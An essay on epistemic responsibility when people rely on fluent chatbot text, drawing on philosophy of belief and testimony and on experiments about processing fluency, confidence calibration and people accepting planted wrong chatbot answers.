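# Fluent AI Text and Human Responsibility for Knowing

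## What does it mean to be responsible for what one knows?

Epistemic responsibility is the responsibility people bear for what they believe and for what they tell others. Philosophers studied it long before computers could write, mostly by asking when a belief is reasonable and what a believer owes to anyone who challenges it. It has since become a practical matter because chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude produce confident, well-formed text on almost any topic at almost no cost, and people form beliefs from that text and often publish whole sentences of it. Whether this weakens the idea that a person does the knowing and must answer for it is partly a philosophical question and partly an experimental one.

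In a hypothetical case, a writer at a patients' charity is preparing a web page about an illness and asks a chatbot how often the illness comes back after treatment. The chatbot produces a polished paragraph that puts the relapse rate at 12%, and she publishes it. The true figure is 21%. A reader who has just finished treatment sees the 12%, thinks the risk is small, and skips a follow-up appointment.

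Nobody in this story knew that the relapse rate was 12%, since nobody can know something false. It is less clear who stated it, though the reader still has a complaint against somebody. The writer did not compose the sentence, the chatbot did not publish it, and the director of the charity named on the page may never have seen it.

Epistemic agency is a person's part in forming, testing and revising their own beliefs. Coeckelbergh (2025), in *AI and Epistemic Agency*, treats it mainly as control over belief, while Poudyal (2026), in *Who Acts, Who Knows, Who Answers?*, emphasises the work of creating, evaluating and justifying knowledge. Epistemic responsibility means that others can rightly expect someone to give reasons for what she believes or states, and can criticise her when the reasons are poor. The charity writer exercised some agency by choosing the question and the tool and deciding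 to publish, but she left out the testing.

### Answering for beliefs nobody chose

Whether anyone can be responsible for a belief is an old puzzle. People do not believe things at will. Even to win a bet, the writer could not make herself believe that the relapse rate is 90%. If people are responsible only for what they do voluntarily, then nobody is responsible for any belief, and the charity could criticise the writer for publishing the figure but not for believing it. Yet people often call one another's beliefs careless or unfair, and seem to mean it.

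Hieronymi (2008), in *Responsibility for Believing*, drops the assumption that responsibility requires voluntariness. She starts from a thin notion that she calls answerability. A person is answerable for something when others can rightly ask for her reasons, if she has any. Someone who believes that the rate is 12% has settled for herself the question of whether it is 12%, so it makes sense to ask on what grounds, even if she turns out to have none. Hieronymi builds here on a comparison of Elizabeth Anscombe's. "None" is a proper answer to the question of how much money is in your pocket, whereas "I have no pockets" shows that the question was out of place. So if the writer says that she had no reason beyond the chatbot's paragraph, she has answered the question, and others can judge her answer.

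The same account explains why belief is not voluntary. People can act for any reason that makes an act seem worth doing, so someone might rearrange the furniture to save space or to spite a spouse. The charity's writer might likewise think it good to believe in a low relapse rate, which would comfort her readers, but that does not settle whether the rate is low. She can do things that will produce a belief, such as looking up a patient registry, and she is responsible for those actions in the ordinary way. But she can believe the claim only for reasons she takes to show that it is true. For Hieronymi, this is why she is answerable for the belief, since it expresses her own assessment of the reasons. Epistemic responsibility then looks much like moral responsibility with different standards. A person can be praised or blamed for how she believes, and perhaps sanctioned by her epistemic community.

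Coeckelbergh is less willing to give up control as a condition of responsibility. He doubts that people can be responsible for beliefs they formed involuntarily and under influences they could not control. His example is Claire, who grew up in a racist environment and later learns that science does not support what it taught her. She is free in principle to change her mind, but AI-driven social media may make this harder by targeting her with propaganda, surrounding her with people who agree with her, or presenting correlations between skin colour and success as explanations. The disagreement with Hieronymi matters a good deal for Claire but less for the charity writer, because nobody was trying to influence the writer's beliefs and nothing in the case stopped her from looking for the study behind the number.

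A writer who pasted in the paragraph without forming any view of the number is a harder case for Hieronymi's account. She settled no question about relapse rates, but she did settle whether to publish, and she is answerable for that decision and for the consequences she foresaw. She did not foresee a skipped appointment. In a footnote, Hieronymi allows that people can be responsible for what they could reasonably have foreseen and did not, because they can have obligations about a state of affairs and neglect them. For a charity that publishes medical figures, that obligation is probably the main basis for responsibility.

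### Three kinds of responsibility, or one

In *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, Shoemaker (2011) argues that a complete theory of responsibility must separate three conceptions of it. He developed them in his 2015 book, *Responsibility from the Margins*, which Talbert (2016) describes in detail in a review of the same title.

Attributability concerns character. An act is attributable to someone when it expresses what she cares about or is committed to, and the fitting response is admiration or disdain. One number pasted in on a busy afternoon may show very little about a writer's character, but a habit of publishing numbers she has never traced to a source would show a good deal.

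Answerability, in Shoemaker's version, concerns a person's judgment, and asking someone to answer for a judgment means asking why they did one thing instead of another. Someone who publishes a chatbot's figure on a medical page can be asked why they didn't look for one in a registry instead, and "It was quicker" is an answer, but a poor one for a medical page.

Accountability concerns regard for other people. Someone is accountable for flouting the demands of a relationship when others may fairly respond with anger, public shaming or something harsher. The charity's readers depend on it to be careful with figures they will act on, so the reader who skipped the appointment can fairly resent what happened.

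Shoemaker's evidence for the split is that a person can be responsible in one of these ways but not another. For instance, a psychopath may deserve disdain for his cruelty but not be answerable for ignoring other people's interests, to the degree that he cannot see those interests as reasons.

Smith (2012), in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, a reply to Shoemaker, argues that answerability is the only kind of moral responsibility. Shoemaker had told two stories about a married couple, Martha and George. In the first, George gives Martha carnations every anniversary, and she is quietly disappointed because she dislikes them. In the second, she discovers his affairs and swings a golf club at him. Shoemaker says that she holds him answerable in the first story and accountable in the second. Smith rewrites the first story so that Martha loses her temper over the carnations.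 Since George has done nothing different, Smith concludes that he bears the same kind of responsibility, and that the stories differ only in how serious his failing is and how others respond to it.

Smith seems right about this, and the point also applies to the charity. The writer did the same thing for the same reasons whether the reader does nothing or sues. But there are good practical reasons to keep a separate word for what others may do to her. Smith grants that legal punishment may have its own conditions. A charity may also owe its readers a correction or compensation even if nobody on its staff reasoned badly. So answerability here means that others can properly demand reasons for a claim, and accountability means liability to blame, sanction or a duty of repair when the claim is wrong.

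Even then, "the charity is responsible" is incomplete. In a study of how research on AI in higher education assigns duties, Poudyal says that a complete statement of responsibility names who is responsible, the claim or decision at issue, the action expected, the standard for that action, the audience owed a justification, and the consequence if the duty is not met. "Verify AI outputs" gives an action and a vague object, but no responsible party, standard, audience, or consequence.

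If the charity's handbook had told staff to use AI responsibly, the writer could have read it without realizing that anyone expected her to open a study. A complete rule might require the writer of a page to trace each medical figure to a peer-reviewed study or a national registry and show the reference to a medical editor before publication. It would also require the charity to correct the page and alert its readers if a figure proves wrong.

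A rule can pass this test and still be unfair. Poudyal worries about people who are held accountable for what they do not control, such as students who must verify a chatbot's answers but lack the sources and background to do so, and proposes matching each party's duties to what it controls. In the charity's case, this would shift some of the burden to whoever decided the page did not need a medical editor.

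### Knowing by being told

Even if the writer had followed the rule and found the study, she would not have counted the relapses herself. She would be taking the word of the researchers, who would be relying on hospital records that other people kept.

In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) formulates this condition as follows: B has good reasons to believe that A has good reasons to believe that p. B's reasons are odd because they show only that A knows what A is talking about and add nothing to the case for p. B may be unable to follow A's evidence even when shown it. Hardwig argues that B's belief is still rational, since otherwise the more a culture knew, the less rational its members' beliefs would be. He accepts the uncomfortable consequence that a rational layperson sometimes ought not to think for herself.

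Experts are in the same position within their own fields. Hardwig reproduces the first page of a physics paper from the early 1980s with 99 authors. About 50 physicists had spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting its data, and a group that analysed roughly a third of the data spent about 60 more. Many of the authors would not have known how a given number in the paper was arrived at. According to Hardwig, either people can know things vicariously, without having the evidence, or only the community knows, and its members are entitled to say "we know" but not "I know". Almassi, in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, rejects both options. He accepts that people depend on others in this way but denies Hardwig's premise that the layperson has no evidence, which removes the paradox.

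None of these positions makes it a fault to rely on others, but they all require the chain of reliance to end with someone who has the evidence, as Hardwig says explicitly. People had followed patients and counted to get the 21% figure, but there may have been no one with evidence for the 12% figure, and the writer had no good reason to think there was.

In *When disclosure rules are not enough*, Mirończuk (2026) asks more than a sound chain of people who put their names to research. On this view, contributors are only nominally responsible for a scientific claim unless they have enough access to the reasons behind it. Nobody could meet that demand for an entire 99-author paper, and Mirończuk applies it only to the claims within a person's own contribution. A charity page is not a research paper, but a relapse rate is a small claim that is easy to trace.

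Many philosophers hold that knowledge is an achievement, so anyone who knows something deserves credit for getting it right. Lackey (2008) argues in *Knowledge and credit* that testimony, or learning something on a speaker's word, refutes this view. Her example is Morris, who steps off a train in Chicago and asks the first adult he sees the way to the Sears Tower. The passer-by, a lifelong resident, says it is two blocks east, and Morris believes it. Lackey thinks Morris plainly knows where the tower is, but that the passer-by deserves the credit for his being right.

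In replies that Lackey quotes, John Greco argues that Morris knows only if he is a reliable receiver of testimony, someone who can tell good sources from bad, and that speaker and hearer can share the credit. Lackey asks how good this ability has to be. Morris can avoid asking drunks and people holding guidebooks, but that hardly explains why he ends up with the right location. An ability to tell honest locals from plausible liars would explain it, but almost nobody has that ability. If knowledge required it, a passenger could not learn from the woman in the next seat that she is a nurse called Amanda.

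Lackey argues that sharing the credit does not help either. In a second example, Fiona drives past the only real barn in a district full of barn façades and correctly believes that she is looking at a barn. Defenders of the credit view say that she is merely lucky and earns no credit. But her eyesight does far more to explain her true belief than Morris's abilities do to explain his, so any standard loose enough to give Morris credit must also give it to Fiona.

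Greco's later paper, *Joint Agency and the Role of Trust in Testimonial Knowledge* (2020), instead treats passing on knowledge as a cooperation between speaker and hearer that depends on trust, and compares it to giving a gift or passing a ball. This describes Morris and the passer-by better, but it doesn't easily fit people who let something slip without meaning to share it.

If the chatbot had given the charity writer 21% instead of 12%, she would have published the truth but deserved very little credit for it, and her reasons would have been just as weak. Answerability is about those reasons, so she owes the same answer in both cases, although nobody would have thought to ask for it if the figure had been correct. Whether a chatbot can tell someone something, as the passer-by did, is a separate question. The passer-by knew where the tower was and meant to say so. If nothing comparable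 is true of the chatbot, there may be a responsibility gap, where someone should answer but nobody meets the conditions for doing so.

### How a language model arrives at "12%"

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. Its developers set those numbers by having the model predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across an enormous body of text and adjusting them to make the actual next token more probable. Further training on sample answers and on ratings of answers gives the replies their helpful, orderly manner. When the writer types her question, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next, the software picks one and adds it to the text, and the cycle repeats until the reply is complete. After the words "the relapse rate is about", the token "12" may get a high probability because reliable sources gave that figure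 many times, or because the illness came up rarely in training and 12 is the sort of number that such sentences contain. The finished sentence can read just as smoothly in either case. Many chatbots now also search the web or work through intermediate steps before they reply, which often catches mistakes.

### Four claims about what AI changes

Worries about AI and responsibility tend to run together four claims, each of which needs its own evidence.

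- People check less. The writer would once have looked for the study, and now she does not. Experimenters can test this by planting errors in AI answers and counting how many people catch them.
- People feel less ownership. Asked about the page, she thinks of 12% as the chatbot's figure and not as hers. This is a matter of how people experience their work, and the usual way to find out is to ask them.
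- Others assign responsibility differently. On learning that a chatbot supplied the number, the reader, the charity's board or a court might blame the writer more, or less, or turn to the company that built it.
- The concept of human agency is itself changing. People stop expecting that behind a published claim there is a person who did the knowing and who can explain it.

Some of these claims can easily be true while others are false. A writer might check nothing and still feel like the sole author of the page, and her readers might blame her exactly as they would have in 2015, whatever she feels about it. Inferring the fourth claim from the first needs particular care, because people see a drop in checking as negligence only if they still think that checking was the writer's job. If the charity's readers are angry that she never opened the study, they are applying the old idea of a responsible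 knower. Evidence for the fourth claim would be more like readers learning that nobody at the charity can say where the number came from, and seeing nothing odd in that.

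## Why does fluent text pass for knowledge?

The chatbot's paragraph about relapse rates was grammatical and orderly, used the right medical words, and contained no hedges. The charity writer had nothing else to go on, so the good prose was probably a large part of why the paragraph was persuasive. Psychologists were studying this effect decades before chatbots existed. They use the term "processing fluency" for the ease with which someone takes in information, and many of them think that people treat that ease as a sign that the information is true and its author is competent.

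### Experiments on easy reading

Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, tested whether people are more likely to judge a statement true when it is easier to read. They showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements, such as "Osorno is in Chile", on a white screen. Some were in blue or red, which are easy to read on white, and others were in green, yellow or light blue, which are harder. The students judged the easy-to-read statements true more often than chance would predict, and the harder-to-read ones about as often as chance. Since the colour of a statement doesn't affect whether it is true, Reber and Schwarz concluded that ease of reading had affected the judgments.

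Oppenheimer (2006), in *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity*, studied how readers judge an author. He took excerpts from six personal statements for graduate study in English and made them harder to read by replacing nouns, verbs and adjectives with the longest synonyms in Microsoft Word's thesaurus. Each of 71 Stanford undergraduates read one excerpt, decided whether to admit the applicant, and rated their confidence in the decision. On a combined scale from −7 (confident rejection) to 7 (confident acceptance), the originals averaged 0.67. Excerpts with a third of the eligible words replaced averaged −0.17, and those with all of them replaced averaged −2.1.

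The statistics behind this famous result are weak. Oppenheimer reports the difference as significant at the 5% level, but the test statistic he gives, F(2, 70) = 2.46, corresponds to a p-value of about .09. Replacing words using a thesaurus may also have made the essays worse. To address this, he ran the procedure in reverse, replacing the long words in a sociology abstract with shorter ones. If mechanical substitution spoils a text, this version should have been rated lower too, but 85 students rated its author as slightly more intelligent than the original's (4.80 against 4.26 on a seven-point scale), a difference right at the edge of significance.

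The colour effect is also in doubt. Aktepe and Heck (2025), in *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments*, ran two online studies modelled on a 2008 experiment with high-contrast and low-contrast text. Participants read the high-contrast statements faster, so the manipulation worked, but did not judge them truer. When Aktepe and Heck pooled their data with the published studies, the effect looked less robust than psychologists had thought.

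The evidence is stronger for repetition, which also makes a statement easier to process. Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants and found that people rate statements they have met before as truer than new ones. After correcting for the tendency of small studies to report large effects, they found a difference of a little over a third of a standard deviation. Earlier studies they review found the effect even in people who knew the relevant facts. But repetition may work partly by strengthening the links in memory between the things a statement mentions, so ease of processing may not explain the whole effect. Overall, ease of processing seems to affect belief somewhat, while typography alone seems to do very little. A chatbot's paragraph is easy to read for reasons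 beyond typography, including its clear organisation and confident tone, and the influence of those features on belief needs separate evidence.

### What the cue used to be worth

People may have learned to associate ease with truth because the two often went together, as Hassan and Barber (2021) say in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*. *Reversing the Truth Effect*, a set of three experiments, supports this. In one of them, easy statements tended to be false during a learning phase, and participants afterwards judged easy statements less true. The habit can therefore change, although *The differential effects of fluency due to repetition* (2015) reports that it is harder to reverse when the ease comes from repetition. Reversing it also takes feedback. The participants in these experiments had a training phase, but the charity writer may never find out which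 of the smooth paragraphs she has read were wrong.

An example with invented numbers shows why trusting fluent text made sense. Suppose 100 people write about an illness, and 50 of them have checked their facts. If 90% of those who checked write fluently, and 30% of those who didn't, there are 45 fluent texts from the first group and 15 from the second. A reader who sees fluent prose can then put the chance that its writer checked at 75%, up from 50% before seeing the prose. Clumsy prose is an even better guide, because only 5 of the 40 clumsy texts, or 12.5%, come from people who checked.

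Now suppose that all 100 writers use a language model. Every text is fluent, and 50 of them come from writers who checked, so the chance that a fluent text comes from someone who checked is back at 50%. Writers who had checked used to be three times as likely to produce fluent prose as those who had not (90% against 30%). Now both groups always produce it, so the reader can no longer learn anything from fluency about whether a writer checked.

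A reader who notices the change loses a useful cue, but one who carries on as before makes the mistake of giving 75% trust to text that warrants only 50%. Even 50% may be too high, because writers who can get polished text without doing any research have less reason to do it. If only 30 of the 100 still check, the chance falls to 30%. The change does help the five careful writers whose clumsy prose, perhaps the result of working in a second language, used to make them look careless.

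Readers would need to tell human and machine writing apart before they could treat fluency as a sign of knowledge in one but not the other. *Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) found that people could not reliably do so, based on 2,318 judgments of news texts from 1,054 participants. The result held for all six language models tested.

### Epistemia

Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist at Sapienza University of Rome, and his colleagues use the term "epistemia" for the illusion of knowledge that arises when plausible wording takes the place of checking (Loru, Nudo and colleagues, 2025, *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*).

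For evidence, they gave six language models the home pages of 2,286 English-language news sites and asked whether each site was reliable. They compared the answers with those of NewsGuard, whose human raters follow a written protocol on editorial standards, transparency and accuracy. The models correctly identified between 85% and 97% of the sites that NewsGuard rates unreliable. They did worse on the reliable sites, and GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Maverick wrongly rejected about a third of them. These errors affected right-leaning outlets most.

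Loru and colleagues suspected that the models relied on associations learned in training and made little use of the pages. Given only a site's web address, Gemini scored 0.78 on a 0-to-1 measure of accuracy, compared with 0.86 when given the home page, and GPT scored 0.77, compared with 0.79. The models had evidently learned a good deal about the outlets' reputations. This may not count against them, because a person who trusts a newspaper on the grounds that well-informed people trust it is relying on others in much the way that Hardwig defended, and does not need to read the front page first.

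In a second experiment, 50 people in Rome and a team of software agents running on Gemini followed the same procedure. They picked five of six criteria, ranked them, read an Italian outlet's home page and up to two of its articles, and judged whether the outlet was reliable. Across the 27 outlets that both groups could assess, the people's verdicts were not meaningfully related to NewsGuard's. The agents caught every unreliable outlet but also rejected 77% of the ones the people had trusted. Both groups ranked factual accuracy first. After that, the agents tended to favour openness about ownership, which the people rarely chose. The people gave more weight to professional writing and whether the language was manipulative.

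In the study that introduced epistemia, people relied on style more than the model did. The sample was small and the participants were young on average, so the exact figures do not mean much, but the result fits the research on fluency. It suggests that chatbot text misleads readers through a weakness they already had.

In *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) build a general theory on the idea. A search engine returns documents for the reader to compare, whereas a chatbot returns one finished answer, so the reader does none of the judging. They argue that this is worse than trusting the wrong expert, because a language model has no beliefs and so can neither deserve trust nor fail to deserve it. They divide human judgment into seven stages and claim that models differ from people at every one.

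| Fault line | People, according to Quattrociocchi and colleagues | Language models, according to Quattrociocchi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding | Start from perception and social contact | Start from text |
| Parsing | Take in a whole situation, including other people's intentions | Cut a string of characters into tokens |
| Experience | Draw on remembered events, learned concepts and an intuitive grasp of objects and minds | Draw on statistical associations between words |
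| Motivation | Have emotions, goals and values | Have no aims of their own |
| Causality | Reason about causes and about what would have happened otherwise | Depend on correlations in text |
| Metacognition | Notice their own doubt and can withhold judgment | Cannot monitor doubt and must always produce an answer |
| Value | Have an identity and real stakes in being right | Predict words with nothing at stake |

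These claims are not equally strong. Those about causality and metacognition depend partly on what models can do, and such claims tend to become outdated quickly. The claim about value does not depend on ability. Unlike the chatbot, the charity writer could lose her job or reputation over the 12% figure.

Cabitza and Colombo (2026), in *Beyond Epistemia*, accept the warning about plausible text but reject the comparison behind it. They point out that the person in the table has a body, a history, colleagues and institutions that catch mistakes, while the model appears without the documents it retrieves, the people who read its output, or the organisation that decides what to do with it. Much of the contrast therefore comes from how the comparison is set up. Individual people also mistake correlation for cause and express more confidence than they should. Much of their reliability comes from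 written records, replication, hostile reviewers and other ways of exposing error.

Cabitza and Colombo propose asking instead about the practice in which someone uses the text. Astronomers and archivists gain knowledge with telescopes and databases, which do not themselves see or remember, because they control what goes into these tools and examine what comes out. Cabitza and Colombo compare two clinicians who use the same language model. One asks it a question. The other uses a system that retrieves the relevant passages of an accredited guideline, keeps them visibly separate from the model's summary, shows where sources conflict, and requires the clinician to verify and countersign each claim before it enters the patient's record. The model may work the same way in both cases, but only the second clinician can trace a claim to its source, and only in the second case is it clear who is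 responsible for the claim.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues had judged additions such as document retrieval to be partial remedies that could even make things worse by making the output more persuasive. That risk is real, but Cabitza and Colombo have the better account of responsibility. The two clinicians are plainly in different positions even though the model lacks beliefs in both cases, so its lack of beliefs can't be what matters. The weak point in the second arrangement is the countersignature, which helps only if the clinician reads the guideline passages and avoids cognitive surrender (adopting the model's answer with little or no scrutiny).

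### How sure it sounds and how often it is right

Confidence persuades people separately from smooth wording. Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite a mock-trial study in which jurors found more confident witnesses more credible. They also cite later work in which people believed a confident eyewitness over a cautious one until they learned from experience that the confidence was misplaced. With a chatbot, the question is whether confident wording indicates that an answer is more likely to be right.

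*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured this with 301 participants. In the first of two experiments, people read a question and a model's answer with its explanation, then estimated the probability that the answer was correct. GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 answered multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions. The researchers also computed what they call model confidence, which participants never saw, from the probabilities the model assigned to tokens. For a multiple-choice question, this is the probability of the chosen letter relative to the other letters. For trivia, they showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and took the probability of "true".

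Steyvers and colleagues compared how well participants' confidence and the models' internal probabilities distinguished right answers from wrong ones. They took every pairing of a right answer with a wrong one and counted how often the right answer had received the higher confidence. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect sorting would score 1. Participants scored between 0.59 and 0.60, and the models' internal probabilities scored between 0.75 and 0.78. On the multiple-choice questions, participants also overestimated how often the models were right.

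So the models held information about their own reliability that their prose did not convey. This complicates the claim that models have nothing like metacognition. A token probability helps show where a mistake is more likely, which is part of what metacognition does. It is not a feeling of doubt, though, and Quattrociocchi and colleagues could say that it falls short of real self-monitoring.

In the second experiment, the researchers had the models write explanations of varying length that opened with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Participants trusted answers less when the explanations expressed uncertainty. They also trusted longer explanations more, although the extra words did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their scores on that task were 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with only a statement of confidence, a difference too small to be meaningful.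 GPT-3.5's long explanations were only about a paragraph, with a median of 115 words.

Steyvers and colleagues then reanalyzed only the cases where the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. People's estimates were closer to the truth in those cases, and they distinguished right answers from wrong ones better. But their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve. Most participants lacked expertise in the subjects, and when they overruled a model they were right 33% of the time, while the model would have been right 39% of the time. Knowing that an answer is doubtful does not supply a better one, but it would have helped the charity writer more than it helped the participants, because she could have opened a patient registry.

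### If the model is usually right

The models in these experiments are old, and the researchers chose questions to produce a wide range of confidence levels, which left the models right only 50% to 63% of the time. Current models do far better on questions like these. Someone might reasonably object that trusting fluent text now carries very little risk.

On average, a person who accepts every answer does take on fewer false beliefs as models improve, from 45 per hundred answers with a model that is right 55% of the time to 5 with one that is right 95% of the time. But the improvement doesn't make fluency a better guide to which answers are right. If all hundred answers from the better model read equally well, reading the prose leaves the chance that any one of them is right at 95%. The model's record supports the trust, and a reader can use that record only by knowing which model wrote the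 text. Visitors to the charity's page don't know this. A much weaker model, or a person with something to sell, could have produced a paragraph that reads just as well.

A high average accuracy can also hide topics on which a model is often wrong. Suppose a model correctly answers 99% of medical questions about common illnesses but only 59% of those about rare ones. If nine in ten questions are about common illnesses, its average accuracy is 95%. A user who has asked mostly about common illnesses will have seen almost no mistakes, and the first answer about a rare one will read like all the others.

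A cue that helps separate right answers from wrong ones saves work even when mistakes are rare. Suppose five of a hundred answers are wrong and a reader has time to check ten. Ten picked at random will contain half a mistake on average. If the model expresses doubt about ten answers, and those include three of the mistakes, checking them will find all three. This is a good reason to want models whose wording reflects their internal confidence, and the reason gets stronger as mistakes become rarer and harder to find by chance.

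Quattrociocchi and colleagues hold that epistemia persists even when every answer is true, because the harm is that the user skips the evaluation. Taken literally, this argument is too broad, because it also applies to someone who looks up a boiling point in a reference book. That reader skips the evaluation too, but people don't consider that a problem, since those who compiled the book did the measuring or relied on others who had.

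Cabitza and Colombo argue that a correct statement can still hide what a reader would need to question it. Suppose the chatbot had given the right relapse rate, 21%, and that this was an average of 10% among the two thirds of patients whose doctors caught the illness early and 43% among the rest. The page would have been accurate, but a reader from the second group could not have known from it that her own risk was more than twice as high.

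## Do people stop judging for themselves when an AI answers?

The charity writer published a wrong figure because she never looked for the study behind it. Her case can't show how common this is, because nobody knows how many other writers checked the study or used a chatbot that happened to be right. Experiments that plant errors in a chatbot's answers can measure how often people accept them.

### Puzzles with an unreliable helper

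Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, ran three experiments of this kind, with 1,372 people and 9,593 attempts at reasoning puzzles. They preregistered all three, recording their predictions before they had the results. They adapted the puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people's first thought is that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

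Each puzzle came with a chatbot running on GPT-4o, which participants could consult or ignore. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random, with a short, confident explanation.

In the first experiment, 121 people worked without a chatbot and solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Another 238 people had access to one, and they solved 71.0% of the puzzles on which it was right and 31.5% of those on which it was wrong. That is 25 points better and 14 points worse (15 in the abstract) than the group without a chatbot. The percentages for the chatbot group include the nearly half of puzzles on which people never opened it.

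Accounts of this research give either 80% or 73% as the rate at which people accepted the chatbot's wrong answers. Both numbers are in the paper. In the first experiment, people who opened the chatbot and got a wrong answer followed it 79.8% of the time. Across all three experiments, the rate was 73.2%. The rate in the first experiment drops to about 42% if it includes puzzles on which the chatbot was wrong but people didn't consult it.

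Even these figures overstate the chatbot's influence, because its wrong answer was the one people tend to think of anyway. Those working alone got more than half of the puzzles wrong. If the chatbot affected only the people who opened it, the 14-point loss overall means a loss of about 27 points on the puzzles where they opened it. So roughly a third of the wrong answers that people accepted replaced a right one. They would probably have got the other puzzles wrong without help.

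People with the chatbot also rated their overall confidence higher, at 77% compared with 65% for those working alone. People who happened to get more wrong answers from it were not significantly less confident. Some of the extra confidence was justified, because the chatbot raised the average score from about 46% to 51% even though it was wrong half the time. It could do this because the puzzles are so misleading that most people do badly on them alone. Both groups were overconfident, and the chatbot made this somewhat worse.

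In the second experiment, Shaw and Nave gave some of the 485 participants only 30 seconds per puzzle. On puzzles without the chatbot, the time limit lowered accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6%. Among people who opened the chatbot at least twice, those under time pressure solved 71.3% of the puzzles when the chatbot was right but only 12.1% when it was wrong. Without the time limit, the figures were 80.0% and 20.4%. Correct answers from the chatbot therefore more than made up for the lack of time. Hurried participants followed wrong answers about as often as the others did (72% against 75%).

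The third experiment, with 450 people, tested whether people would be more careful if they had a reason to be. About half earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3% of the wrong answers they got from the chatbot, compared with 20.0% in the other group. They also accepted slightly more of its right answers, so they had not simply become suspicious of every answer.

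| Share of puzzles solved | No chatbot | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Third experiment, no pay or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Third experiment, pay and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

Pay and feedback improved every score, but they did not reduce the harm done when the chatbot was wrong. Without pay and feedback, people scored about 12 points lower with a wrong chatbot than they did alone. With pay and feedback, they scored about 19 points lower. The increase may be noise, because each person did only one puzzle without the chatbot, but there is no sign that the gap shrank. Since people received the pay and feedback together, the experiment can't show which made them more careful.

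### Surrender or reasonable trust?

Shaw and Nave distinguish cognitive surrender from cognitive offloading. Offloading means giving a task to a tool while continuing to reason, as when a driver uses GPS but still notices that the road ahead is closed. Someone who surrenders stops reasoning and may come to think of the chatbot's reasoning as their own.

Surrender and offloading differ in how people think, but the researchers measured them by people's answers. When the chatbot was wrong, the researchers counted following it as surrender, and overriding it to give the right answer as offloading. They classified 73.2% of these cases as surrender and 19.7% as offloading. In the remaining 7.1%, people rejected the chatbot's answer but still got the puzzle wrong.

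The measure misclassifies some people. It counts a participant as surrendering even if she works through the chatbot's explanation and finds it convincing. It counts another as offloading even if he glances at the chatbot, distrusts it on principle and solves the puzzle alone.

Reasonable trust would produce the same pattern of scores. Suppose someone solves 46% of such puzzles alone and expects the chatbot to solve 90%. To get the most right answers, she should accept everything it says. She will then do very well when it is right and very badly when it is wrong, which is a more extreme version of what Shaw and Nave found. They grant that deferring to a better system can be the best choice, so they can't treat the gap in accuracy as evidence of faulty reasoning.

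Shaw and Nave argue that if people follow a chatbot because they think it is accurate, seeing it make mistakes should weaken their deference. In their third experiment it did, and people who got feedback overrode the chatbot about twice as often. They still accepted about 58% of its wrong answers, although someone who can solve 64% of the puzzles alone should stop relying on a chatbot that is right only half the time. But they had only six puzzles with the chatbot, and the feedback on the last one came too late to use. The experiment shows that many people could have caught more of the errors than they did in the ordinary condition, but it can't show how many of them had stopped thinking.

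The experiment also can't show how often people end up with false beliefs in ordinary use. Shaw and Nave made half of the chatbot's answers wrong, using the most tempting wrong answer each time. Current chatbots rarely fail on short puzzles like these. The 80% figure is best read as an estimate of what people do when a chatbot makes a plausible mistake that they could detect with some effort.

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) comes closest to replicating the result with different questions. Across five experiments, 3,132 people answered six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could say they didn't know. The researchers chose details that rarely appear in online text, and a model, Step 3.5 Flash, that almost always got them wrong.

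In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, and people who could consult the model declined 6%. In a repeat with prerecorded wrong answers, the figures were 44% and 3%. The results were similar when the advice appeared on screen without anyone asking for it.

People who have just looked something up have less reason to say "I don't know", so a drop in that answer is to be expected. The drop in accuracy is more worrying. With no money at stake, people with AI got 9.2% of the questions right, compared with 27.5% for people without it, so many of them must have given up an answer they knew or would have guessed correctly. They were also more confident, averaging 76 out of 100 against 30 for people without AI.

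Financial stakes had little or no effect on how often people declined to answer, whether or not they had AI. The researchers offered 10 cents for a right answer, took away 10 cents for a wrong one, and left the total unchanged for "I don't know". They had predicted that these stakes would make people decline more often, and that access to AI would weaken that effect. When AI was available, the stakes did lead people to consult it less and get more answers right. But in the third experiment, where a reminder of the stakes came with every question, people with AI still declined only 8% of the questions, compared with 41% for people without it. Based on the averages, someone with AI would have lost about 36 cents over the six questions, and someone without it about 3 cents.

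Marcoccia and colleagues' conclusion that this can't be sensible delegation doesn't quite follow from the fact that the advice was usually wrong. The participants had no way of knowing how bad the advice was, and people without AI rated their confidence in their own answers at only 30 out of 100 on average. Someone that unsure of a detail in a film might reasonably prefer the answer of an AI trained on a great deal of text about films. The researchers acknowledge that nobody has tested whether people would stop saying "I don't know" to the same degree when the advice is usually right.

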